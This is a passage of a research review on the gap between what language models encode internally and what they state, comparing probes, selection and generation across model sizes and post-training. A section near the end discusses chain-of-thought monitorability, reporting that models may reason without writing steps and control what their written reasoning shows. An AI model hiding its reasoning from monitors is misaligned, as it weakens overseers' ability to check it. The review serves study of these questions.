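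A name's spelling also reveals a good deal about its culture. A classifier given only the letters identifies the culture with an accuracy of 0.60. Comparing that classifier with the 1.2B Llama's output would show a "gap" of 0.51, even though the classifier has no access to the model. The probe is more accurate than the classifier by 0.19 in the 1.2B Llama and by 0.28 in the 8B one, so the larger model does seem to encode more about the names. In the smallest Gemma 4, the probe's accuracy is 0.61, which is indistinguishable from the classifier's, so that model's gap of 0.34 is not evidence of hidden cultural knowledge.

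A multiple-choice control makes the two tasks more alike. The model picks the name from ten options, the figures who fill the same role in the ten traditions, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time for both the model and the probe. Averaged over the 18 models, accuracy was 0.79 for the probe, 0.67 for selection and 0.26 for free generation. Switching from free generation to selection therefore shrinks the average gap with the probe by 0.41, from 0.53 to only 0.12.

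The study reports these averages to show that the main loss occurs in generation. Its figures for individual models also show how the two parts change with model size. Each cell below gives the figure for the smallest model in a family, then the figure for the largest.

| Family | Probe | Selection | Generation | Probe minus selection | Selection minus generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (1.2B, 8B) | 0.79 → 0.88 | 0.20 → 0.74 | 0.09 → 0.25 | 0.59 → 0.14 | 0.11 → 0.49 |
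| Phi-4 (3.8B, 14B) | 0.83 → 0.86 | 0.52 → 0.86 | 0.20 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.55 |
| Gemma 4 (2B, 31B) | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.41 → 0.95 | 0.27 → 0.43 | 0.20 → −0.26 | 0.14 → 0.52 |
| Yi 1.5 (6B, 34B) | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.42 → 0.83 | 0.13 → 0.26 | 0.35 → 0.00 | 0.29 → 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B, 7B) | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.40 → 0.67 | 0.12 → 0.24 | 0.35 → 0.13 | 0.28 → 0.43 |

The overall gap declines slowly because two large changes partly offset each other. The distance from probe to selection shrinks in every family and disappears in Phi-4 and Yi, while the distance from selection to generation grows in every family. The 1.2B Llama exaggerates both changes because it rarely answered with an option letter, so its selection score mostly reflects a formatting failure. Larger models get much better at choosing the right name but only somewhat better at producing it. The study's conclusion that scale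 does not close the gap is therefore true of generation but not of selection.

The 31B Gemma 4 selects the right name 95% of the time, while the probe's accuracy is 69%, so the model must contain more information about these names than the probe can find. The probe had only about 216 entities to learn from in each round of training, and it never saw the culture mentioned in the prompt. Its scores are best read as a minimum for what the models encode, and in the largest models that minimum is too low to show how much they encode but don't say.

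The wrong answers suggest that much of the missing 0.41 is not knowledge that the models have and fail to express. When a model failed all five phrasings of a question, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. The errors should be more consistent if a famous name like Zeus were displacing a stored answer. The selection test does show some sign of a bias toward famous names, since 49% of the errors on Roman figures went to the Greek counterpart, compared with the 11% that random errors would give.

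Some of it looks like recall failure, though, where the model stores the name but does not reliably give it when asked. The study also asked each question in a living language associated with the culture, such as Finnish or Hindi. Accepting a correct answer in either language raised the share of recovered names by 0.08, a relative increase of 36%. A control with extra English phrasings indicated that the increase came from the change of language rather than the extra attempts.

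### Grammar across 101 languages

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* reports the sharpest decline of any of these studies, but it uses no probe. It compares two tests of the model's output, much like the easy and demanding grammar tests of Hu and Frank. The gap is the accuracy found by comparing the probabilities the model gives a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, minus the model's accuracy when it is asked which of the two is correct.

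In the base versions of Gemma 3, this gap falls from 0.473 at 1B to 0.070 at 27B in the seven languages with the most text on the web. Nearly all of the change comes from the replies. The 1B model already gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 98.7% of the English pairs, so the probabilities had little room to improve, while its replies were near chance. At 27B, the probabilities favored the grammatical sentence in an average of 98.6% of pairs across the seven languages, which implies that the replies were correct for about 91.6%.

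The post-trained versions start with a smaller gap in the same languages, and it falls from 0.228 to 0.038. In the 36 languages with the least text, the gap barely changes (0.035 to 0.047). Sentence probabilities are not far above chance in those languages, so the gap is small because the models know little that their replies could leave out.

Not all other model families follow the same pattern as Gemma 3. The next table shows post-trained models' results averaged over all 101 languages. Each cell gives the smallest model's result, then the largest's.

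| Family | Sentence probability | Explicit reply | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 27B) | 68.0% → 79.5% | 54.7% → 74.0% | 13.3 → 5.4 |
| Llama 3 (1B, 8B) | 71.0% → 79.2% | 49.6% → 57.3% | 21.3 → 21.9 |
| Qwen 3 (0.6B, 30B) | 70.4% → 78.1% | 50.3% → 68.7% | 20.1 → 9.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 (0.8B, 35B) | 74.3% → 82.4% | 54.4% → 80.5% | 20.0 → 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 (2B, 31B) | 72.3% → 76.1% | 63.1% → 82.3% | 9.2 → −6.2 |

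In Llama 3, both scores rise by about 8 points, so the gap does not shrink. But the largest Llama tested has only 8B parameters, and the trend can depend heavily on which sizes are included. In Qwen 3, the gap is 20.1 points at 0.6B and 27.5 at 8B, then drops to 6.5 at 14B.

The negative gap in the 31B Gemma 4 means that the model does better when asked than its sentence probabilities suggest. Neither test measures everything the model encodes about grammar, and the hidden states could contain more than both tests show. The difficulty of answering in a particular format, which Hu and Frank found holds back small models, shrinks in most of these families. This improves what models express, but it doesn't show how well their answers keep up with their hidden states.

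### Growth at the input and at the output

A larger model could give better answers because it encodes more about the text it reads, or because it makes better use of what it encodes when it replies. In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by applying one probe to the hidden states of the text being judged, averaged over its tokens, and another to the hidden states of the model's reply.

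Waldis and colleagues used five yes–no tasks with 5,000 items each, covering grammar, stereotypes, coherence, everyday knowledge and tracking who believes what. A typical item is "Ali is 35 years older than Wei. Ali is Wei's parent", which stops making sense if "parent" is changed to "child". The main experiments used 7B or 8B models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. They put the instruction before or after the text, or replaced it with four worked examples.

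Changing the prompt in this way shifted the input probe's accuracy by at most 0.7 points in either direction and the output probe's by up to 2.2 points. The output probe's accuracy was also much more closely related to the accuracy of the model's answers, with a rank correlation of 0.62 across models, tasks and prompts, compared with −0.15 for the input probe. Models therefore did not tend to answer better on tasks where the text's own hidden states were easier to read.

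To test causation, Waldis and colleagues then blocked attention, the operation that lets a token's hidden state draw on earlier tokens, between the instruction and later parts of the prompt. Cutting off only the text being judged from the instruction lowered answer accuracy by 4.0 points and the input probe's score by 0.8. Cutting off everything after the instruction lowered answer accuracy by 58.0 points, but it again lowered the input probe's score by only 0.8 and the output probe's by 3.0.

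The models had been right about 66% of the time, so a drop of 58 points leaves them at about 8%, far below the 50% that guessing between yes and no would give. Most replies must therefore have stopped being a yes or a no, which Waldis and colleagues acknowledge when they call the drop an upper bound on the loss of relevant information. The small effect on the input probe is more useful because it shows that the models encode whether a sentence makes sense even when its tokens have no access to the question.

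The averages combine tasks with different results. Blocking attention from the instruction to the text lowered answer accuracy by 13 points in the grammar task but raised it by 6 points in the task about people's beliefs, so the instruction may even have interfered with the reading of the stories in the beliefs task.

To study size, Waldis and colleagues tested six Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 32B and four OLMo 2 models from 1B to 32B.

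| Growth from smallest to largest | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 30% | 46% |
| OLMo 2 | 20% | 30% |

In both families, what the probe could recover grew with model size about one and a half times as much at the output as at the input, and less evenly. At the input, all the Qwen2.5 models start at similar levels in the early layers, then the larger ones climb higher. At the output, the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models stay low throughout, while the 7B and 32B models rise much further and stay high over many more layers. Waldis and colleagues take this to mean that larger models improve mainly at turning information into answers. Similarly, in Acharya and colleagues' letter tasks, the signal grew with size at the end of the question but not at the word itself.

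The input still gained 20–30%, so larger models encode more about what they read. The figures are also relative increases, so without the starting levels they don't show whether the output caught up with the input or how much of the input's information remains unused.

The output probe can also score well by reading the answer the model has just given. It reads the hidden states of the reply, which is normally a single "yes" or "no", and those states are bound to reflect which word it is. Consistent with this, the probe's predictions match the model's answers most often in the earliest layers, where a token's state has changed least from the word itself. To the extent that the probe is reading the answer, the growth at the output shows only that larger models answer better. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the probe lost only 3.0 points in the blocking test, when most of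 the yes and no replies had disappeared.

Instruction tuning produced the same contrast more strongly. Waldis and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on identical prompts. At the input, the two versions were nearly indistinguishable, apart from slightly higher accuracy in the upper layers of the tuned models. At the output, probes could read considerably more information from the tuned models, especially in the knowledge and reasoning tasks, and the tuned models also gave better answers. This fits the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that post-training mostly changes how a model expresses what it learned in pretraining. The output probe has the same weakness here, because a base model that doesn't follow the instruction gives fewer usable replies to read, but this doesn't affect the input result.

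### A gap that is widest in the largest model

One result seems to contradict the general decline. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and found the widest gap in GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model they tested. They cut off each piece of reasoning after its first 10% and had the model continue from there in two ways. In the free version, the model continued as usual eight times, and they counted how often it reached the right answer. In the forced version, they added a phrase introducing the final answer, and the model had to give that answer immediately.

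The table shows the results on 500 competition mathematics problems. "Thinking" refers to a mode in which Qwen3 reasons at much greater length. The last column is 10% of the average reasoning.

| Model | Free | Forced | Gap in points | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 70% | 25% | 45 | 288 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 75% | 34% | 41 | 288 |
| Qwen3-8B, not thinking | 74% | 21% | 53 | 70 |
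| Qwen3-32B, not thinking | 76% | 29% | 47 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 22% | 70 | 82 |

Wang and Zhu say the answer is already recoverable from the model's state but the forced reply fails to extract it. However, they use no probe, and the free version lets the model do the remaining 90% of the work. A correct final answer shows that the model can solve the problem from that point, not that its hidden states already contain the solution.

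Their examples fit this reading. One problem defines f(x) = 2ˣ and asks for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))), which is 256. All eight free continuations got it right, while the forced answer was 4, the value of f(f(1)). The model had apparently got partway through the calculation. The gap also shrinks as more of the reasoning is left in place, from 54 points at 10% to under 5 at 70%, as expected if the model works out the answer along the way.

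The gap measured this way tends to widen as models become more capable. GPT-OSS-120B solves 96% of the problems without interruption and 92% when it continues freely from the 10% mark, so its free score is close to its ordinary accuracy. Its reasoning is also short, averaging 823 tokens compared with 2,878 for the 32B Qwen3 in thinking mode, so its forced answer comes after about 82 tokens rather than 288. A strong model with concise reasoning will therefore show a wide gap even if it encodes no answer in advance.

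GPT-OSS-120B also comes from a different family, so the comparison mixes size with training and reasoning style. Within Qwen3, the gap on the mathematics problems is 4–6 points smaller at 32B than at 8B. On graduate-level science questions, the gap is nearly the same at both sizes (38 and 39 points with thinking, 26 and 25 without).

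## What the largest models store but fail to recall

Outside researchers cannot train probes on OpenAI's and Google's strongest models because the companies do not let them record the models' hidden states. They instead infer what a model stores by asking for the same fact in different ways. The main study of this kind found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 can reproduce nearly every fact in a test built from Wikipedia if they first see the passage leading up to it. Without the passage or any reasoning before they answer, they fail to reliably recall about a quarter to a third of the facts.

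### Inferring what a model encodes from its replies

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, examined the candidates that models ranked just below their wrong and "unsure" replies, and often found the correct answer among the most probable ones. They also found that prompts allowing "unsure" as a reply can suppress correct answers. This method requires output probabilities, which are unavailable for most closed models.

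In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use only the text of a model's replies to distinguish two reasons for a wrong answer: the model never stored the fact (an empty shelf), or it stored the fact but cannot reach it (a lost key). They start with a fact from a Wikipedia passage, such as that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

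Two tasks test whether the model encodes the fact. Both give the model the passage up to just before Paterson's name. In the first, the model continues the text, much as it did in pretraining. The second adds a question asking for the bassist's name, because a chat model might continue the text sensibly without giving the name.

Four more questions, asked without the passage, test whether the model knows the fact. Two ask for the bassist, one in words close to Wikipedia's and one in everyday language. The other two are reverse questions, which give Paterson's name and ask for the band. The model answers all four both without "thinking" and with it, which means writing intermediate reasoning before the answer. It always does the encoding tasks without thinking, so that it cannot work out a fact it has not stored.

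The model replies to each question eight times, and its grade is

g = correct replies ÷ (correct + incorrect replies)

Partly correct and unclear replies do not count. The model passes if g is above 0.5, which takes at least five correct replies when all eight count. In the study's terms, a model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two passage tasks, and knows it if it passes all four questions. The table illustrates the study's five profiles using the Paterson fact and invented numbers of correct replies out of eight.

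| Profile | Better passage task | Worst question, no thinking | Worst question, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Recall failure | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Direct recall | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Recall with thinking | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Inference without encoding | 3 | 2 | 6 |

In the fourth row, the model might name Paterson reliably but name the band only half the time unless it thinks first. In the last row, it cannot finish the passage but answers correctly after thinking, perhaps by going through what it has stored about Glasgow musicians. The label "recall failure" covers only facts that the model still misses after thinking.

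### What thirteen models encode and recall

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts: four sizes of Gemma 3, GPT-4.1 and its mini version, three GPT-5 models, and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. The models gave about 4.5 million replies, including those to multiple-choice versions of the four questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the replies, and its grades matched those of a GPT-5-based grader on 98.2% of a sample. The newest models tested were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, so the results do not cover the GPT-6 generation.

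The table shows eight of the models. Every figure is a percentage of all facts with gradable replies, and the fourth column is the second minus the third.

| Model | Encoded | Directly recalled | Encoded, not directly recalled | Recall failure, even with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 13.4 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 32.5 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 40.2 | 32.8 |
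| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 40.2 | 31.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 29.9 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 33.7 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 35.5 | 17.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 25.9 | 10.9 |

In Gemma 3, encoding failures fall from 85% of facts at 1B to 23% at 27B. Recall failures rise from 13% of facts to 32%, and from about an eighth of all failures to more than half. Recall failures make up 75% of failures in GPT-5 and 87% in Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but encodes and recalls fewer facts.

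In the study, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95–98% of the facts tested. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode but do not directly recall 26–34% of all tested facts. As a share of only the facts each model encodes, this is 26% for Gemini 3 Pro and 35% for GPT-5.

Thinking recovers 40–65% of the much smaller group of facts that a model encodes but does not directly recall. It recovers 21.5 of the 33.7 points in the fourth column for GPT-5 (64%) and 14.9 of 25.9 for Gemini 3 Pro (58%). The 40–65% range applies only to the GPT-5 and Gemini models, which were trained to think before answering. The other models were only prompted to reason step by step, which recovered about 34% of such facts in GPT-4.1 and 21% in the 27B Gemma.

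### How recall can improve while more facts go unrecalled

In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a later summary of the study, Calderon and Yona (2026) conclude that scaling improves what a model stores more than what it can access. The fourth column seems to support them, because the share of facts that Gemma 3 encodes but does not directly recall triples between 1B and 27B, although access also improves a great deal.

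Out of every 1,000 facts, the 1B model encodes 143 and directly recalls 9, which leaves 134 unrecalled. The 27B model encodes 764 and recalls 362, which leaves 402. Unrecalled facts therefore rise from 13% to 40% of all facts, but they fall from 94% to 53% of the facts that the model encodes. If e is the share of facts that a model encodes and r is the share of those that it directly recalls, then

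unrecalled share of all facts = e × (1 − r)

| | e | 1 − r | e × (1 − r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.143 | 0.937 | 0.134 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.638 | 0.630 | 0.402 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.764 | 0.526 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.981 | 0.264 | 0.259 |

From 1B to 27B, e grows more than fivefold while 1 − r falls by less than half, so the gap, e(1 − r), widens. Between 12B and 27B, the two changes cancel out. Once a model encodes nearly everything, e can barely grow, and further improvements in recall shrink the gap. Gemini 3 Pro fits that pattern, but its smaller gap cannot be attributed to size, because Google does not publish the model's size and its training differs from Gemma's.

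This helps explain why gaps mostly shrink in the probe studies. Probes often scored well even on the smallest models, so better answers mostly narrowed the gap. The smallest model in the Wikipedia test encodes only one fact in seven, so there are few encoded facts it could fail to state.

The fall in 1 − r probably understates how much recall improves with size. The 27B model presumably encodes many obscure facts that the 1B model doesn't, and obscure facts are harder to recall. The improvement would likely be larger on a fixed set of facts.

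Calderon and colleagues also suggest that the "hidden knowledge" Gekhman and colleagues found with probes may consist of facts that models would recall in the right context. That is plausible, but neither study applied both methods to the same facts.

### How much of the gap comes from the definition

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, and as known only if it passes all four of the others. This rule would produce a gap even if all six tasks were equally hard. Suppose a model passes each task with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It would be scored as encoding 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts but knowing only 0.9⁴ = 66%, so about a third of all facts would look stored but unrecalled. These figures are close to the results for GPT-5, so the rule may explain part of its gap.

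A model that can answer a question can usually answer a rewording of it, so real results are not fully independent. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 comparisons. The direction of the question matters much more. Without thinking, GPT-5 passes both ordinary questions for 82.9% of the facts it encodes and both reverse questions for 74%. If success in one direction were unrelated to success in the other, it would pass all four for 61% of those facts. It actually does so for 65%, so the two directions are nearly independent.

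About half of GPT-5's gap therefore comes from counting the reverse questions. If knowing a fact only required answering the ordinary questions, GPT-5 would fail to recall 17% of the facts it encodes instead of 35%. That comparison is also fairer, because the passage tasks and the ordinary questions have the same answer. Finishing the passage shows that a model can produce "Paterson" when given the band, which doesn't establish that it can name the band when given Paterson.

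Calderon and colleagues argue that models store the reverse link but fail to recall it. Their evidence is that reverse questions in multiple-choice form are no harder than ordinary ones, and are easier for 9 of the 13 models. But a model may be able to answer these questions without the reverse link. If "Love and Money" is one of four options, the model can start from the band, recall its bassist and match him to the question. A correct answer would then show only that the model stores the fact in one direction, which the passage tasks had already established.

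The passage might also help a model guess a fact it never stored. Passages average 116 words, and a text about a Scottish band makes a missing city much easier to guess. Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro reject facts that looked easy to guess, but its judgment is only a partial safeguard. Testing models on facts that became public after their training would measure guessing directly.

If GPT-5 could correctly guess half of the facts it hasn't stored, its measured 95.3% would correspond to roughly 90.6% actually stored. The conclusion that it stores nearly everything would hardly change.

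The smallest model's results are far more sensitive to guessing. If the 1B model could guess 13% of the facts it hasn't stored, its stored share would shrink from the measured 14.3% to 1.5%, and the share of stored facts it fails to recall would drop from 94% to about 40%. The apparent improvement from 1B to 27B would then vanish. With the same correction, the unrecalled share still falls clearly between 4B and 27B, from 70% to 50%. The Gemma 3 trend is therefore more reliable from 4B upwards.

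Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with other pass marks, up to 0.99. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures made up a larger share of the errors under stricter pass marks. Faulty questions probably have little effect on the results. The researchers checked 237 facts where four leading models all failed the same question and removed 43 of them. In another sample of 50 facts that three of the four models got wrong, they found only three errors.

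### Thinking as an aid to recall

Direct recall is weakest for obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a difference of 5 percentage points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a difference of 21 points. They conclude that the strongest models have trouble with rare facts mainly because they fail to recall them.

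That is right as a count of failures, since models fail to recall far more obscure facts than they fail to encode. But they encode nearly all facts, which makes the gap in encoding between popular and obscure facts look small. In log odds, popularity makes a larger difference to encoding (2.4) than to recall (1.2). Obscure facts are 11 times as likely as popular ones not to be stored, but only 2.4 times as likely to go unrecalled once stored. Rarity therefore still affects what a model stores, although this effect now accounts for few missed answers.

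Thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for obscure facts and 11 for popular ones. In GPT-5 it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on ordinary ones, which cut the difference between them from 9 points to 2. These gains are surprising at first, because the questions need no chain of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations, using the example of where the band Oasis played its first show (the Boardwalk club in Manchester).

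If thinking only made the replies more varied, it would increase the number of questions with at least one correct reply out of eight, but not the number with nearly all replies correct. In the GPT-5 models and most of the Gemini models, thinking increased both numbers. In the three larger Gemma 3 models, step-by-step prompting increased the number of questions with at least one correct reply but reduced the number with nearly all correct, so variety may explain most of the effect in those models.

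Or the model might infer the answer from other facts, such as that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. Third, thinking might help the model recall a fact it has stored. Writing about the band's early days would create a context like the Wikipedia passage, and the model would then produce the club's name.

Calderon and colleagues favour this last explanation. In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that direct recall had missed, but under 20% of the facts the models did not encode. This difference fits aided recall but doesn't rule out inference. The researchers concede that inference would produce some of it too, since a model that lacks a fact often lacks the related facts needed to infer it. Facts that even a strong model fails to encode are probably also harder in other ways, and there are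 few of them, about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro.

The strict rule for knowing a fact also magnifies the benefit of thinking. In the earlier example of independent tasks, raising the pass rate on each question from 90% to 96% would raise the share of known facts from 66% to 85%. Thinking could therefore "recover" more than half of the unrecalled facts just by making a model slightly more reliable on questions it could usually answer.

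### Reasoning that models do not write down

Direct recall is one of the abilities a model can use without writing any intermediate steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links these abilities to pretraining, which it measures by perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

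OpenAI found that base models with lower perplexity reason better without written steps, and that some architectural changes also help. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can instead make models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect indicators of how well people can monitor a model through its written reasoning, but expects such monitoring to become harder as models improve. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for the UK AI Security Institute that many properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

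*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and gives the looped transformer as an example of such an architectural change. A looped transformer passes each token through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. GPT-6 Astra reportedly has this design.

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured how much unwritten reasoning has improved. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks without letting them write anything before answering. For each model, they estimated how long people need for the tasks that the model gets right half the time. This time is about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019 (95% interval 167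 to 691).

Some of the benchmarks test factual recall, so part of this growth may come from better access to stored facts. Ward and colleagues also warn that having to give a short answer is unfamiliar to models trained to reason at length, which would make three minutes an underestimate. The same problem may have lowered the direct-recall scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3, although those models also had to do the passage tasks without thinking.

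When a model gets better at reasoning without writing out its steps, the gap between what it encodes and what it says can narrow in one way and widen in another. It narrows because the model turns more of what it encodes into correct answers. It may also widen because the intermediate results behind those answers are in the model's hidden states but not in its text. Studies that score only final answers would detect only the narrowing.

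## What supervised fine-tuning changes, the representation or the answer

A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so comparing the two involves fewer confounding differences than comparing models of different sizes. If the gap narrows after supervised fine-tuning, the training may have improved only the answers, or it may also have changed what the hidden states encode. In the most detailed experiments so far, fine-tuning mostly changed how a model uses what it has read. But it also changes how some models represent the text itself, and an ordinary probe can miss this.

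### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that pretraining supplies almost all of a model's knowledge and abilities, and later training teaches it which format to use with users. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65B base model on only 1,000 selected examples. Human judges rated its replies as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* found that base and tuned models choose nearly the same token at most positions, and that the differences mostly involve style.

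We can learn little about the knowledge gap from this evidence. A verdict on a statement can depend on a single token, "True" or "False", so two models can agree on almost every token and still give opposite verdicts.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) calls the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. In three model families, scores on objective benchmarks kept rising as a power law with the number of fine-tuning examples. Suitable post-training also made models better at combining new knowledge to answer questions.

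The dispute is partly about what the hypothesis means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restate it in terms of program length. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T using θ

The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of weight changes. The hypothesis is then that, given a pretrained model, a short program is enough to perform many hard tasks. Gains from further data don't refute this, since a higher performance target may require a longer program.

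On GSM8K, the three pretrained models tested scored below 30% without help, but a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32B Olmo 3 to 72.2%. The 7B Olmo 3 needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score of 67.6%. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved its score. Post-training apparently made an existing ability much easier to reach, although the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which could explain part of the effect. The measurements depend only on the model's outputs, so they don't show whether its hidden states changed.

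### The same prompt for both versions

Laubrock tested the hypothesis on the internals of six open base models (4 to 12 billion parameters) and their final post-trained versions. For OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5, the developers also released versions saved between the stages.

Both versions of a model received the same plain-text prompt, without the markers that normally surround a chat message. The answer score was the log odds of the two possible answer words, such as "True" and "False", averaged over both orders of the options. Laubrock did not use generated text. The d′ of this score measures how well the answers rank the items. A base model may assign little probability to either word. On the true-or-false questions, the Gemma 3 base models assigned the two words only 18–32% of their probability, so their results are less reliable.

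The measured effect of fine-tuning also depends on where the probe is placed. A probe on the text's own tokens measures how the model represents the text, while a probe on the last token measures what information is available for the answer. Waldis and colleagues found that instruction tuning made almost no difference to probe results on the text but a large difference on the reply.

### Two gaps on true and false statements

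Laubrock used 748 pairs of negated statements about cities and 748 pairs of statements on diverse facts. Each pair has one true and one false statement. The table gives d′ for the three families with saved stages (OLMo 2 7B, Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 3 7B Think). The probe is refit and applied at the last token, two-thirds of the way through the network. The gap is the probe's d′ minus the d′ of the answers. With 748 pairs, d′ cannot exceed 4.54.

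| Statements and model | Probe, base → final | Answers, base → SFT → final | Gap, base → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated, OLMo 2 | 4.54 → 4.54 | 0.80 → 3.36 → 3.10 | 3.74 → 1.44 |
| Negated, Apertus | 4.54 → 4.54 | −0.88 → 4.54 → 4.54 | 5.42 → 0 |
| Negated, OLMo 3 | 4.54 → 4.31 | 4.54 → 3.77 → 3.80 | 0 → 0.51 |
| Diverse facts, OLMo 2 | 2.15 → 2.05 | 1.79 → 1.77 → 1.84 | 0.36 → 0.21 |
| Diverse facts, Apertus | 1.95 → 2.09 | 1.41 → 1.64 → 1.68 | 0.54 → 0.41 |
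| Diverse facts, OLMo 3 | 1.89 → 1.64 | 1.61 → 1.35 → 1.34 | 0.28 → 0.30 |

In OLMo 2, the gap on negated statements falls by 2.30 in d′, entirely because the answers improve. SFT alone reduces the gap to 1.18, and the later stages widen it slightly to 1.44. This remaining gap looks large only because d′ magnifies small differences when performance is nearly perfect. In AUROC, the answers improve from 0.71 to 0.99, which is almost as good as the probe.

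After post-training, OLMo 3's gap on diverse facts barely changes because the probe and answer scores fall by similar amounts, 0.25 and 0.27. A study that tracked only the gap would find no effect, even though the model had become worse at judging facts and its internal signal had become harder to read. The drops are smaller in Qwen3 8B, where the probe score falls from 2.28 to 2.15 and the answer score from 1.94 to 1.77, while the gap goes from 0.34 to 0.38.

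Laubrock suggests that post-training helps where a model's answers fall short of what it represents. On diverse facts, the base models' answers already did about as well as the probe, which left little room for improvement. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged negated statements perfectly, so they had nothing to gain.

The negative score of the Apertus base model means that it leaned more towards "True" for false statements than for true ones. To find out why, Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements ("The city of Bokaro is in India") and applied it to negated ones. Before SFT, the probe ranked the negated statements in the wrong order in both OLMo 2 (d′ = −1.28) and Apertus (d′ = −1.43). It had apparently learned whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the "not". After SFT, the same kind of probe ranked negated statements in the right order in both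 OLMo 2 (d′ = 0.69) and Apertus (d′ = 3.05).

This casts some doubt on the perfect probe scores in the table. Every statement in that test contains a negation, so a probe trained with matches labeled "false" can score perfectly just by detecting whether the city and country match. The hidden state doesn't have to combine the fact with the negation. Some of the 3.74 gap may therefore exist because the base model had not combined them, rather than because it encoded the correct answer but didn't output it. The probe trained on simple statements can't use this shortcut, and its change of sign suggests that SFT altered the representation at the last token as well as the answers.

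### A judgment that post-training makes worse

Laubrock also asked the models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, using short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. Probes at the last token separated human from AI texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. Classifiers that only counted words did at least as well on the chats (1.73) and were almost perfect on the other two, so the signal consists largely of ordinary vocabulary and style.

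The models made little use of it in their answers. Many scored near chance, and several favoured the answer "AI" more for human texts than for AI texts. Large commercial models also struggled with this task. In pilot work, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 7% and 14% of their own chat messages as AI-written, respectively.

Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average across the six families (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). With identical prompts, the final model did worse than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons. Averaged over three wordings of the prompt, the drop was 0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with every wording. The average decline is therefore reliable, but it is a weak predictor of how post-training will change any one model.

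Most of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning. On the textbook summaries, Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at that stage and then stayed near zero, while OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50 and then barely changed. Sixteen labelled examples in the prompt improved most models, but post-trained models still did worse than their base models in all five comparisons.

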